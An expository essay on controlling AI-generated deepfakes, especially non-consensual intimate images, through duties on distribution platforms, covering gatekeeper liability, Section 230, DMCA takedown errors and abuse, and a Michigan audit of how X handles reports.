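# Distribution platforms as chokepoints for controlling harms from generative models

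## What a distribution chokepoint is and who could be made responsible

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that a generative model has made or altered. Deepfakes are synthetic media that show a real person doing or saying something that never happened. Making one used to take skill, but since about 2022 anyone who can type a request or upload a photo has been able to do it. Film studios and teachers use the technology, and so do people who fake election recordings, impersonate celebrities in scams, or make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). NCII means sexual images of a person, real or synthetic, shared without their consent.

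Many governments have responded by placing duties on distribution platforms rather than on the companies that build the models. A distribution platform, or host, is a service that stores and shows material its users upload, such as a social network, a forum or a video site. These laws are based on the idea that hosts are chokepoints, meaning intermediaries that harmful activity must pass through, so that controlling them affects many wrongdoers at once. How far this is true depends on what else lies between the model and the viewer.

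### From model to viewer

Suppose a man makes a fake nude of a former colleague from one of her holiday photos and puts it online.

The chain starts with the model developer, which trains an image model and decides how to release it. A law could require the developer to keep sexual images out of the training data, refuse requests for nudes of real people, or put a traceable mark in every output. These duties work while the model runs on the developer's computers, but once the developer publishes the model for download, people can strip the safeguards out of their copies.

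The man probably never uses the model directly. He uses a website or phone app built on it, perhaps one that only makes fake nudes from photos of clothed people. Lawmakers can ban an app like that outright. They can also hold responsible the app store, payment company, advertising network and model-hosting site it depends on.

The man is the obvious person to blame, and on paper he can often be held responsible under criminal law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs). The host where he posts the picture could have to remove it on report, block new copies, suspend his account, or check uploads before they appear. A search engine, which may be how the woman's next employer finds the picture, could have to drop the page from the results for her name. Few laws apply to someone who only looks at a picture, unless it is child abuse material, but a viewer who saves it can upload it again, quite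 possibly to a different host.

### When it makes sense to enlist a third party

Apart from the man, and the operator of an app that exists to undress people, nobody in this chain set out to hurt the woman. Making them answer for it needs a justification. The standard one comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined liability for private parties who did not commit the misconduct but could disrupt it by refusing to cooperate. He had lawyers and accountants in mind, whose clients need their services to carry out a fraud. The internet scholar Jonathan Zittrain later applied the theory to online services, and Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for using it:

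1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. The gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent people who deal with the gatekeeper and find the relationship harder because of its new job.

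NCII easily meets the seriousness requirement. The reliability requirement is harder for hosts to meet because it depends on where else wrongdoers could go. An accountant's refusal can stop a fraud if other accountants also refuse, but a social network's refusal stops a poster only if every other site also refuses the picture or has too small an audience to matter.

The cost of detection depends on what the host has to recognise. Software can detect that an image is sexual, but not whether the woman in it agreed to its being posted, or always whether she is real. She knows whether she agreed, which is why so many laws require a host to act only after she reports the image, a system called notice and takedown. Zittrain borrows Kraakman's distinction between a bouncer, who turns people away on some simple ground, and a chaperone, who watches a client closely over time and steers what the client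 does. A host that acts on reports is close to a bouncer, while one that has to judge everything its users post is closer to a chaperone, though it has millions of clients and knows none of them as a lawyer would.

### The argument for acting at distribution

The case for picking the host out of all these parties has three premises.

1. Models are many, and anyone can download some of them, so no set of safeguards at the developers will cover all the ways of making a fake.
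2. Hosts with a large audience are few.
3. Making a fake is easier than getting people to see it, and most of the harm comes from people seeing it.

If all three hold, duties on a modest number of companies will catch most of the harm, whichever model produced it.

The best-supported premise is that developers cannot stop all harmful output at the source. Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024), in *Moderating Synthetic Content*, give several reasons. People can remove the guardrails from openly released models, and users keep finding ways round the guardrails on closed ones. Some output is also harmless as fiction and becomes harmful only when someone passes it off as real, which a host can sometimes see but a developer cannot. Fisher, Howard and Kira conclude that hosts should enforce the same rules against harmful material whether a person or a machine made it, partly because the tools for detecting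 synthetic content are weak. Under this approach, a host can take down a fake nude without having to prove that a model made it.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan popularised the premise about audiences in a 2023 essay on disinformation for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argued that getting people to see and believe a false story has always been harder than producing one, and that generative models do little to make it easier. They have since argued more broadly that most defences against misuse belong downstream of the model.

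The argument that harm depends on distribution is persuasive for propaganda, which fails if nobody sees it, but it carries over badly to intimate images. Wide distribution did cause the damage when fake nudes of the singer Taylor Swift spread in January 2024. One image on X (formerly Twitter) drew 47 million views before X suspended the account. But *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026), which recounts the Swift case, also describes a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where boys used generative software to make sexual fakes of girls in their year. A picture like that can do harm with an audience of perhaps thirty, all of whom know the girl, and it can reach them through a group chat without ever appearing on a large public host.

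The claim that hosts are few has a similar limit. It holds for general social networks, but much less so for the small forums and pornography sites where people go to look for this material.

### The economics of making platforms pay

A host that is well placed to act might do so without any law, since few users want a site full of abuse. Spier and Van Loo (2025) examine this argument in *Foundations for Platform Liability* and reject it for most cases. They start from the premise that the person who uploads a fake could prevent the harm most easily, by not uploading it. Ideally, he would pay damages and the platform would not. But he is often anonymous, abroad, or too poor to pay, and then the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter him.

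The platform, meanwhile, earns money from him. He looks at advertisements like anyone else, and a viral fake keeps other people on the site. A platform has a reason to protect its own users, who may leave, but very little reason to protect anyone else, and the victim of a fake nude suffers whether or not she has an account. Spier and Van Loo call such victims involuntary bystanders and consider them the strongest case for liability, for the same reason that economists want factories to pay for pollution.

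How much the platform should pay in damages is a separate question. Let *H* be the harm a post does to others, *B* its benefit to users, *R* the revenue it brings the platform, and *D* the damages the platform owes. Society is better off without the post when *H* is greater than *B* + *R*. A platform acting in its own interest removes the post when *D* is greater than *R*.

Suppose a post causes harm *H* = 40, benefits others by *B* = 15 and earns the platform revenue *R* = 10. The post should be removed, because its harm exceeds its total benefit of 25. If damages *D* equal the full harm, the platform does remove it, because 40 exceeds its revenue of 10. If *R* is instead 30, the total benefit is 45 and the post should stay up, but the platform still removes it because damages of 40 exceed its revenue. Setting *D* = *H* − *B*, here 25, corrects this. The platform then keeps the post when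 its revenue is 30 and removes it when its revenue is 10. In general, it removes the post when *R* < *H* − *B*, which is the same as *B* + *R* < *H*, so its interest matches society's.

This matters most for material with some value, such as a crude parody of a candidate. Most people would put *B* at zero for NCII, and the correction then disappears. A court would also need figures for *H* and *B* that nobody has. Spier and Van Loo concede that designing a workable system of damages will take much more work, but they point out that the present American rule amounts to setting *D* at zero in every case.

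One objection to liability is that it leads hosts to remove too much. A host can be held liable for leaving up a bad post but loses little by deleting a good one, so when in doubt it deletes. Lawyers call it collateral censorship when one party silences another to protect itself. Wu (2011), a legal scholar, thinks this danger is the rationale for giving intermediaries immunity, and that immunity is the wrong response where the danger is absent. *Shielding the Messengers* (2012), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil-liberties group, extends the concern from lawsuits to duties to filter or block, which force hosts to monitor their users. Another objection is that a firm that polices others on the state's behalf can gain wide authority without being accountable to anyone, a risk that Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* (2020) warns about in badly designed schemes.

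Spier and Van Loo accept that over-removal is a real problem. They would address it by making platforms pay, in ordinary cases, only if they failed to take reasonable care, and by giving users notice and an appeal. They suggest a stricter standard of care for sexual material and a more forgiving one for speech about elections. Lawsuits are also expensive. They cite estimates that victims receive only about 40 to 57 cents of each dollar defendants pay.

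The reported evidence on whether liability would kill innovation is mixed but leans against that fear. One study of manufacturers found that research spending rose with liability risk at low and moderate levels and fell at high ones. Another found that caps on damages were associated with fewer patents for medical devices. All of this evidence comes from physical products, though, so it is of little help on the question that matters most for hosts, which is whether they would respond to liability by deleting their customers' speech.

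### Section 230 and the British alternative

American law addressed platform liability long before economists studied it. In 1991 a federal court compared CompuServe, an early online service, to a library and held that it was not liable for a defamatory item it had no reason to know about. In 1995 a New York court compared its rival Prodigy to a newspaper, because Prodigy screened its users' posts, and held it liable. Under these rulings, a service that screened posts was worse off than one that did not.

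Congress reversed the Prodigy result in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Courts have read this broadly, so a person depicted in a fake nude that stays on a site generally can't win damages from the site, even if it ignored her report. The immunity doesn't cover federal criminal law or intellectual property, and in 2018 Congress also excluded some claims over sex trafficking. Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it.

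California's AB 2655, a 2024 law, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive synthetic content about elections in the months around a vote. X and others sued. In August 2025 John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, struck the law down because it conflicted with Section 230 by making platforms responsible for videos that other people had made. The plaintiffs had argued mainly from freedom of speech, but he didn't need to decide that question. Even a carefully drafted state duty to take down fakes can therefore fail on Section 230 alone.

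Congress can create a federal duty despite Section 230. It did so for copyright in 1998 and for intimate images in 2025, with the Take It Down Act.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to search engines and to services where users share material. These companies must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering the most serious kinds, and take illegal material down swiftly once they know about it. The Act's priority offences include sharing intimate images, real or fake, without consent. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It judges whether a company's systems are adequate rather than ruling on individual posts, so someone whose picture stays up can complain to Ofcom but can't get the picture removed that way. The European Union's Digital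 Services Act also relies on regulators and large fines.

### The argument for going back upstream

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues think victims cannot get an effective remedy from either of the usual targets, users or platforms. Victims can sue the users who make fakes for defamation, for placing them in a false light or for inflicting emotional distress, but they first have to find them, and a classmate or an anonymous stranger seldom has the money to pay damages. Platforms have the money, but Section 230 protects them. The obstacles to suing users are practical and would exist in any country, whereas platforms are protected by a single American statute. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues say that repealing or rethinking Section 230 may be desirable, but they don't expect it to happen soon. Their survey of legislation leaves out the Take It Down Act, which imposed a federal removal duty on platforms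 without changing Section 230.

Another proposal would hold the companies that develop generative AI liable as manufacturers of a defective product. American courts developed product liability and could extend it without new legislation. A generator would count as defective if it let people easily and anonymously make sexual images of identifiable people. To avoid liability, a company would have to make outputs traceable, probably with a watermark, and allow sexual images only from text descriptions, not from photos of real people. Victims could claim compensation or, in some cases, the company's profits.

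The proposal has legal weaknesses, which its proposers mostly acknowledge. A company will argue that the user caused the harm. Product liability also usually requires a physical injury, but the injury from a fake nude is mainly emotional.

Openly released models are a bigger difficulty. Gordon-Tapiero and her co-authors suggest that a developer could meet its duty by releasing its code under a licence that forbids removing the safeguards, and that liability could pass to whoever removes them. But that person may be as anonymous and short of money as the users they already consider impractical to sue. Their fallback argument is that removing safeguards takes some expertise, and that a small obstacle is enough to put off most teenagers. That is plausible, but only until someone with the expertise builds an app that people without it can use.

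Zittrain predicted this shift twenty years ago. As file-sharing moved to networks with no central operator, he expected those who wanted control to target the software's developers instead of the services.

### Four ways to measure a takedown system

Whether duties on hosts contain the harm is partly a matter of counting, and four measures do most of the work.

Time to takedown is how long an item stays available, measured from either its posting or the first report. The two measures can differ greatly. A host can remove every picture within an hour of a complaint even though the pictures have been up for a week on average, because victims took that long to find them. For an image that goes viral on its first day, only the time measured from posting reflects the damage.

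The share of unlawful items removed is the number a host took down divided by the total on its service. Hosts rarely publish this share, and mostly can't, because nobody has counted the undetected items. If a host announces that it has removed a million items, readers can't calculate the share without the total.

Suppose a site holds 1,000 unlawful images, and its host removes 1,200 items, of which 900 are unlawful. The host has removed 90 per cent of the unlawful material, and 75 per cent of its removals (900 of 1,200) were right. The other 300 were of lawful posts. Neither percentage means much alone, since deleting the entire site would raise the first to 100 per cent.

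The share of abusive notices is the proportion that people filed in bad faith to get lawful material removed. It differs from the rate of wrong removals because people can report the wrong picture by mistake and hosts can reject malicious notices. Bad faith is hard to prove from the notice itself, so most published figures count notices that were wrong or suspicious without establishing the motive.

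## Copyright takedown notices: errors and abuse

Figures on wrongful removal and abusive notices are scarce for synthetic media, but they go back decades for copyright because American hosts have run notice and takedown since 1998. Sending a notice now costs almost nothing, much less than it did then. A public archive collected 876 takedown notices between January 2002 and August 2005. In 2025, copyright owners and their agents asked Google Search to remove more than five billion links.

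### How the DMCA procedure works

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to settle a dispute between copyright owners, who wanted online services to be liable for their users' copying as a publisher would be, and the services, which objected that nobody could vet millions of posts in advance. Under the safe harbour in Section 512, a host owes no damages for what its users post if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material that the copyright owner reports. A host may refuse a notice, but it then risks a lawsuit in which a court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful.

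Suppose a homeowner writes a blog post about a builder who botched her roof and includes a photo from his website to show what he promised. The builder wants the post removed.

1. **Notice.** The builder writes to the blog's host, identifies the photo and the post, gives his contact details and states that he believes in good faith that her use is unlawful. He swears under penalty of perjury only that he has authority to act for the photo's owner. He does not have to swear that she infringed.
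2. **Removal.** The host takes the material down, normally before hearing from her, and tells her that it has done so.
3. **Counter-notice.** She can reply that the removal was a mistake. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, she must give her name, address and telephone number, consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court, and agree to accept legal papers from the person who complained.
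4. **Restoration.** The host forwards her reply to the builder. Unless he sues, it must put the material back after no less than ten and no more than fourteen business days.
5. **Penalty.** If he knowingly misrepresented that the photo infringed, he owes damages and legal fees under section 512(f). She faces the same penalty for a false counter-notice.

Hosts must also have a policy for closing the accounts of "repeat infringers". Most use a strike system, in which a notice usually adds a strike to the user's account even though it is only an accusation.

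The builder faces little risk under section 512(f). In *Lenz v. Universal* (2015), a case about a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, a federal appeals court held that before sending a notice, a sender must consider fair use, the American exception that covers much criticism and parody. But the court also held that an honest belief that the material infringes is enough, even if that belief is unreasonable. The homeowner would therefore have to prove that the builder did not honestly believe the material was infringing.

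The Act gives the right to file a counter-notice to a host's own users, which excludes publishers whose pages a search engine removes from its results. A newspaper whose article is dropped from Google's results, for example, has no right under the Act to be told about the notice or to contest it.

### How many notices were wrong

For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders. They also studied notices from Lumen, the archive that publishes those companies choose to send it. Lumen received 108 million removal requests between May and October 2013, 99.8 per cent of them aimed at Google's web search. The team, most of them law students, checked a random sample of 1,826 requests by hand.

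In 4.2 per cent of the sampled requests, the page plainly did not contain the work the sender had named. In one notice, a music trade body reported the film *House of Usher* as a copy of a song by the singer Usher. Across all 108 million requests, that rate implies about 4.5 million such errors, with a sampling margin of 2 to 7 million. Some senders were still reporting links to Megaupload, a file-sharing site, in 2014, although American authorities had shut it down in January 2012.

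Another 28.4 per cent of requests were questionable enough that a person should have reviewed them. About half of these did not properly identify the copyrighted work or the allegedly infringing material. The rest mostly involved possible fair use or complaints that were not about copyright.

All the requests in that sample appeared to come from automated systems, so the team drew a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, where individuals and small businesses mostly write their own. Seventy per cent of these were questionable. One person had sent more than half of the sample, and every one of her requests was probably invalid. Without her requests, the share was 36.8 per cent, still higher than for the automated requests.

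A commentary from Nova Southeastern University objects that the study groups clerical errors with abuse. This is a fair criticism of the 28.4 per cent figure, which is weak evidence of motive. It does not apply to the 4.2 per cent, which is the figure to rely on. Even that is probably low, because in about a quarter of cases the page had already gone and the team assumed that the request was valid. Google paid for part of the work but saw none of it before publication. The bigger limitation is that the study counted requests, not removals, so it gives no rate of over-removal. It also covers only requests sent to one company in 2013.

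### Why wrongly targeted users seldom object

Counter-notices are supposed to correct these errors. In the interviews, only one respondent reported receiving more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and some services that handled thousands of notices had received none. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2017) compared older studies and found that between 31 and 47 per cent of notices were questionable, while users typically contested fewer than 1 per cent.

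Recent counter-notice rates vary by service. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, received counter-notices to 1.83 per cent of the valid notices it handled in the second half of 2024. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* for the first half of 2025 lists four counter-notices or appeals for the 54,357 copyright reports that the company acted on. Most of those reports seem to have concerned unauthorised streaming, and people who stream pirated material have no valid grounds for objecting to its removal. A low rate can mean that the removals were correct or that people with valid objections did not file them.

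Hosts told Urban and colleagues why users don't contest takedowns. Few users know copyright law, and the notice reads like a threat. Sending a counter-notice risks a lawsuit, possibly from a film studio, and gives the complainant the user's name and address. One host had seen allegedly abusive ex-husbands report their former wives' photos to find out where the women lived. Another noticed that users mostly did not contest their first two notices, which were not necessarily fair, but became "much more animated" at the third, when they stood to lose their accounts.

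Delay also discourages people from contesting removals. Some large hosts remove material within minutes, but the law makes the user wait at least ten business days to get it back. YouTube removed several of John McCain's presidential campaign advertisements this way in October 2008, weeks before the election. Hosts are often unsure that the law protects them if they restore material, and many have terms of service that let them leave it down.

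The counter-notice procedure is easiest to use for people who are beyond the reach of a lawsuit. One rights holder sent nearly 9,000 notices to Google over two years and received seven counter-notices. Two followed the rights holder's own administrative errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites. An honest user who can be sued in an American court takes a much larger risk by filing a counter-notice. Copyright law at least gives that user the option, which Congress left out of the Take It Down Act.

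### From thousands of requests to billions

About fifteen years ago Google received 250,000 takedown requests in a year. In 2025 it received over five billion, or close to 10,000 a minute, according to *A DMCA “Bot War”* by TorrentFreak, a news site that covers piracy and copyright. Link-Busters, a firm that works for book publishers, sent more than 3.2 billion of them.

Google removed about 54 per cent of the reported links. Another 35 per cent were not in its index, because the senders' software predicts the addresses that pirate sites will use next. Google puts these on a list that keeps them out of future results. Eight per cent were repeats, and Google declined to act on about 3 per cent (150 million links).

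That 3 per cent counts only the mistakes that Google noticed, so it is not an error rate. The reported links included Wikipedia entries, *New York Times* articles and official government pages. TorrentFreak observes that Google spots such errors well when the site has an audience and a reputation, but it presumably misses more of those that affect small sites. Lumen describes an ordinary notice, sent on behalf of a performer on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content, that led Google to drop unrelated pages on science and the environment.

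The 2013 error rate can't be assumed to hold today either. Link-Busters concentrates on a small set of pirate libraries and has a good record, so the growth in requests may have come mostly from accurate ones. Bing refuses an even smaller share of requests than Google's search engine does. Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests* shows that Bing accepted 99.71 per cent of the 254.7 million links reported to it in the first half of 2026. That count leaves out requests that failed a preliminary check, but at such a high acceptance rate, the accuracy of removals still depends almost entirely on how careful the senders are.

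### YouTube's open form and its restricted tools

YouTube offers a comparison that the search engines can't, because it runs several removal systems side by side and lets different people into each. Anyone can fill in its public web form. The Copyright Match Tool, which finds copies of a video and leaves the decision to the claimant, is open to members of YouTube's revenue-sharing programme and to people who have already made a valid request. The Enterprise Webform serves large rights holders and a few anti-piracy firms. YouTube published these results for requests made between July and December 2023:

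| Outcome | Public web form | Copyright Match Tool | Enterprise Webform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video removed | 86.30% | 94.93% | 98.60% |
| Request judged abusive | 6.17% | 0.96% | 0.00% |
| Request otherwise invalid | 6.48% | 4.04% | 1.34% |
| Removals that drew a counter-notice | 7.5% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

"Abusive" here means that YouTube's reviewers thought the claimant had probably lied about owning the work. The figure covers only attempts they caught, so the true share is higher by an unknown amount. The share on the web form was higher in the first half of 2021, at 8.6 per cent, and was still above 6 per cent in 2025.

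With Content ID, an approved rights holder gives YouTube a reference copy of a song or film, and software compares every upload with it. When the software finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, track its views or take its advertising revenue. Rights holders chose the revenue for over 90 per cent of claims in 2025. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, 4,454 rights holders made 2.5 billion claims that year, while 295,531 people and firms used YouTube's web form. Content ID accounted for 99.48 per cent of all copyright actions on the site.

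Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of those claims, or 0.51 per cent, and won 67 per cent of the disputes, defeating roughly 8.7 million claims before any appeal. An uploader also wins if the claimant fails to answer within 30 days, so some of these claims may have been valid but not worth defending. Uploaders who lost a dispute and appealed won about 75 per cent of the time.

The 99.5 per cent of claims that went undisputed were not necessarily correct, because an uploader who loses a few pence of advertising on a holiday video has no reason to argue. Bad reference copies can also do a lot of damage before anyone complains. A news channel once uploaded NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover, which led to claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert avoided relying on disputes by uploading several thousand of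 their own videos in private mode and observing how Content ID responded. They judged the matching technology advanced and criticised the institutional arrangements around it.

Users contested 9.9 per cent of removals requested through YouTube's web form in 2025, filing just over 267,000 counter-notices. That rate is far higher than other hosts report. YouTube also screens counter-notices, and in late 2023 it forwarded only 21 per cent to the claimant. It rejected 76 per cent because they left out required details or did not explain the user's right to the material. A typical inadequate explanation is "I gave credit to the copyright owner". Some of the rejected users may have had valid reasons that they could not express in legal terms.

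### Organised abuse

One kind of fraud on this system exploits the way reviewers compare texts and dates. Someone who wants to hide a news article copies it onto a blog or a fake news site and gives the copy an earlier date. They then send Google a notice claiming that the newspaper copied the article from them. Because the texts match and the copy looks older, the complaint seems valid. If Google accepts it, the article stays on the newspaper's site but no longer appears when people search for the name in it.

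In April 2022 Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, reported finding more than 30,000 notices to Google that looked like one organised effort of this kind, many of them in the names of media companies that apparently did not exist. The pattern was visible only across many notices, and only because Google had deposited them in an archive where someone could compare them.

Some reputation management firms sell this service. In February 2023 journalists published leaked documents on Eliminalia, a Spanish company whose clients, according to Lumen, included scammers, spyware companies and convicted criminals. Shortly before the leak, Lumen's researchers had described a campaign on behalf of a Russian oligarch that was still succeeding when they wrote. They later found signs of another, against articles about a Russian Olympian. YouTube calls people who use this technique "backdaters" and lists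 them among its common types of abuser, alongside impersonators, reputation managers and competitors.

In November 2023, Google filed a lawsuit in a federal court in California against two men, whom it believed to be in Vietnam, and a number of unnamed associates. It accused them of opening at least 65 Google accounts and using them to send thousands of fraudulent takedown notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. According to the complaint, the targets were mostly rival online sellers, many of them in the printed T-shirt trade, and some notices were sent in the names of well-known companies. A shop loses customers as soon as it disappears from search results, so a rival can profit from an absence of only a few weeks.

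Google based its suit partly on section 512(f), so the penalty has some use against fraud on this scale. But it took one of the world's richest companies to sue defendants on another continent. The shops had lost more than Google had and were much less able to sue.

### Notices written by AI

Most of the software behind these billions of requests is ordinary matching software, some of it twenty years old. Evidence that senders now use generative AI is recent and comes mainly from hosts. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) accuses a company called Enforcity of sending large volumes of AI-generated notices about material that does not exist on WordPress.com. Between July and December 2025, Automattic's staff reviewed 838 reports from Enforcity that they could not act on. Automattic says that it repeatedly told Enforcity and several other senders that it did not host the material,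 and that the notices kept coming.

Automattic suspects that clients pay takedown firms for each notice, regardless of its quality. This is a guess about other companies' contracts, but it would explain why the firms report pages that don't exist. If a notice costs nothing to write and earns a fee when sent, the firm has no reason to check the page.

None of these 838 reports would have removed anything, because there was nothing to remove, but they took staff time away from honest complaints. Generative models could help more with a fraud like backdating, because they can fill an invented newspaper with other stories and a staff page, which a suspicious reviewer would look for. Lumen calls the campaign around the Olympian "potentially automated", and its evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

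### Which safeguards reduced abuse, and who paid for them

Limits on access have the strongest statistical support. The abuse rate on YouTube's open web form is at least six times that of any restricted tool. Part of that gap comes from differences in who uses the tools, since a film studio under contract to YouTube has little reason to impersonate anyone. Restricting access also limits the damage from false claims it does not prevent. Someone denied access to Content ID can still lie on the web form, but a false request there affects one video or a handful, while a false reference copy in Content ID can affect thousands.

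Restricting access to Content ID fails badly when a dishonest claimant gets in. In 2021, American prosecutors charged two men with using Content ID to collect millions of dollars in advertising revenue on music they did not own, a case that TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* mentions. Both later pleaded guilty. The restriction also burdens honest small claimants, because a musician with forty songs must search for copies with weaker tools or go through a service provider that has access.

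Vetting senders also prevents fraud better than it prevents careless errors. In the 2013 sample, 95.4 per cent of requests came through Google's programme for trusted senders, which was meant for organisations with a proven record of accuracy. These senders made most of the errors that Urban and colleagues found.

Better reporting channels seem to reduce careless notices. Cloudflare reports in *Innovating to address streaming abuse* that it gave several large rights holders a direct software connection for sending reports, told them which reports were too poor to use, and checked their claims against its own data. Copyright reports on the sites it hosts rose from 11,508 in the second half of 2024 to 124,872 in the next six months, and the share it acted on rose from 12 to 44 per cent. Notices that are easy to send can still be accurate if senders are told what was wrong with earlier ones.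 However, Cloudflare did this with a few large firms that wanted to be accurate, and it would not work on someone who backdates material to support a false claim.

Identity checks would be a bigger obstacle for the backdater. The DMCA asks for the sender's name but does not require anyone to verify it, which allegedly allowed one group to operate 65 accounts. YouTube's reviewers ask for more information when a request looks odd, but the company does not report how much abuse this prevents. Giving a name is a serious burden for some honest claimants. Women whose intimate pictures appear online sometimes use copyright notices to get them removed, because whoever takes a photo normally owns the copyright in it. If the host passes a notice to Lumen, Lumen generally displays the rights holder's name as it appeared in the notice. Publishing notices exposed the backdating scheme, but it can also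 reveal who is trying to get a picture removed.

YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for attempted abuse, but new accounts are free, and the abuse rate on its web form has stayed above 6 per cent. Urban and colleagues proposed requiring senders to swear to the substance of a claim under penalty of perjury, lowering the standard for recovering damages from people who make bogus claims, and increasing those damages. The Nova Southeastern commentary replied that such penalties would punish small copyright owners for clerical mistakes. The image-search sample supports this concern, since individuals in it made more mistakes than professionals.

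A small charge for each rejected notice would fall most heavily on those who send many of them. Enforcity would have paid 838 times in six months, while a photographer who filled in the form wrongly would have paid once. The charge would not reach senders who use false names, so it would require some identity check. A woman trying to remove her own picture would need an exemption from both the charge and the check.

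## Reporting fake nudes to X: the Michigan experiments

A woman who finds an intimate picture of herself on a social network usually has two ways to ask for its removal. She can report it under the network's rules against non-consensual nudity or, if she owns the copyright, send a copyright notice under the DMCA. In 2024 researchers at the University of Michigan tested both routes on X. At the time, a host that ignored a valid copyright notice risked paying damages, while no federal law required it to act on a nudity report.

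### Fifty posts of women who do not exist

For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make five nude pictures. Each showed a different invented woman from the waist up, with her face visible. The team opened ten X accounts and posted every picture once from each, making 50 posts. They reported the posts of five accounts as copyright infringement and those of the other five as non-consensual nudity, then tracked the posts for three weeks. Both groups contained the same five pictures, so the pictures could not explain a difference in outcome.

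The team made the ten accounts as similar as it could. Each had a name made up of a first name and random digits, had no photo or biography, and followed 10 to 15 popular accounts about sport, photography, cooking or pets. Every post carried the same three pornographic hashtags and no caption. The team used five more accounts, one for each invented woman, to report each post separately through X's web forms. The nudity reports stated that the woman was in the photo, had not consented to its being posted and wanted it removed immediately.

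The team ran trials before settling on this design. Putting a watermark on the original picture did not speed up removal. When the team reported one copy of a picture, X did not remove another copy, even on the same account, so a real victim would have to find and report every copy herself. When X answered a short copyright message by asking for more information, the team wrote a longer one with the legal declarations the DMCA requires.

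X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours. The average was 20.3 hours and the fastest was about 13. Over three weeks, it removed none of the 25 pictures reported as non-consensual nudity and did not reply to those reports. X temporarily suspended the five accounts reported for copyright infringement and emailed each of them the full notice. It neither suspended nor contacted the other five accounts, although its written policy calls for immediate and permanent suspension of anyone who originally posts non-consensual nudity.

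Those times are counted from when each report was filed. The team left the pictures up for 10 to 12 days before filing the nudity reports, and for 17 to 19 days before filing the copyright ones, partly to see whether X would find them unaided, which it did not. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that online material reaches its peak audience within about 30 hours, and that popular hashtags lose attention after 17 hours. So even a victim who sent a copyright notice as soon as her picture appeared would have lost most of the period in which removal helps her.

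### How much fifty posts can show

X seemed to handle the copyright reports in batches, removing all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals are closer to five decisions. If the reporting route made no difference and X acted on five of the ten batches at random, the probability that all five would be copyright batches is 1 in 252. Chance is therefore a poor explanation even when counting batches instead of individual removals.

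The test is much weaker evidence of how often nudity reports fail. If the 25 failures were independent, they would rule out a true success rate above about 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Five independent failures would rule out only rates above about 45 per cent. According to the news site Candid.Technology, X reported removing more than 150,000 posts for violating this policy in the first half of 2024, but a success rate cannot be calculated from that figure without the number of reports X received.

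The two kinds of report also differed in more than legal force. The copyright form asked for a link to the original picture and a formal declaration, which gave X something to check. The nudity form asked for official identification, which an invented woman does not have, and the paper does not explain what the team supplied. X allows adults to share nudity consensually, so its reviewers would also have had to decide whether the woman in a picture tagged as pornography had agreed to its posting. These differences might explain some delay or a request for more evidence, but they are a poor explanation for three weeks of silence, since X had replied to the inadequate copyright message in the trials.

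The team made all five women white and had them appear to be between their mid-20s and mid-30s, to keep racial or age bias from affecting the comparison. The results therefore don't show how X treats reports from anyone else. The posts also averaged only eight views each, and X may respond differently to a picture that is spreading.

*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), a university article, quotes the audit's lead author, Qiwei Li, as concluding that "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies." That is a fair reading of the audit, which predates the federal removal duty that took effect in May 2026. Li also says that legal pressure works and "platform goodwill doesn't," but a test of one company can't support a claim that broad.

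### Ethical problems and false notices

The audit depended on deceiving X, so the company could not consent to it. The university's review board ruled that the study was outside its remit because it involved no human subjects, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of how little such boards can guide this sort of work. Image generators sometimes reproduce a face from their training data, so the team ran each picture through facial recognition and reverse-image searches and used only those that matched nobody. They chose X over Reddit because Reddit's volunteer moderators would have had to look at the pictures, and they did nothing to promote the posts. No precaution could change the fact that developers often train sexual image models on pictures of people who never consented.

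The team filed the copyright notices under invented names, with randomly generated American addresses, and claimed ownership of AI-generated pictures. American copyright protects only works with a human author, so it is doubtful that anyone owned these pictures, but X removed all 25. The experiment was meant to measure speed, but it also showed that a false copyright claim could get a picture removed within a day. The team defended the notices as a necessary breach of the rules, and said that 25 more made little difference to a company that receives over 150,000 a year.

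Hosts tend to delete when in doubt, so the same thing could happen under the new federal duty. In Hindi's article, Li warns that a law requiring fast removal could lead to other material being taken down too.

### Why the woman in the picture seldom owns it

Copyright notices worked for the invented women in the experiments, but many real women cannot honestly send one. A woman who sent a former boyfriend a selfie owns the copyright in it and can send a notice. If he took the picture, or filmed her without her knowledge, the copyright is probably his.

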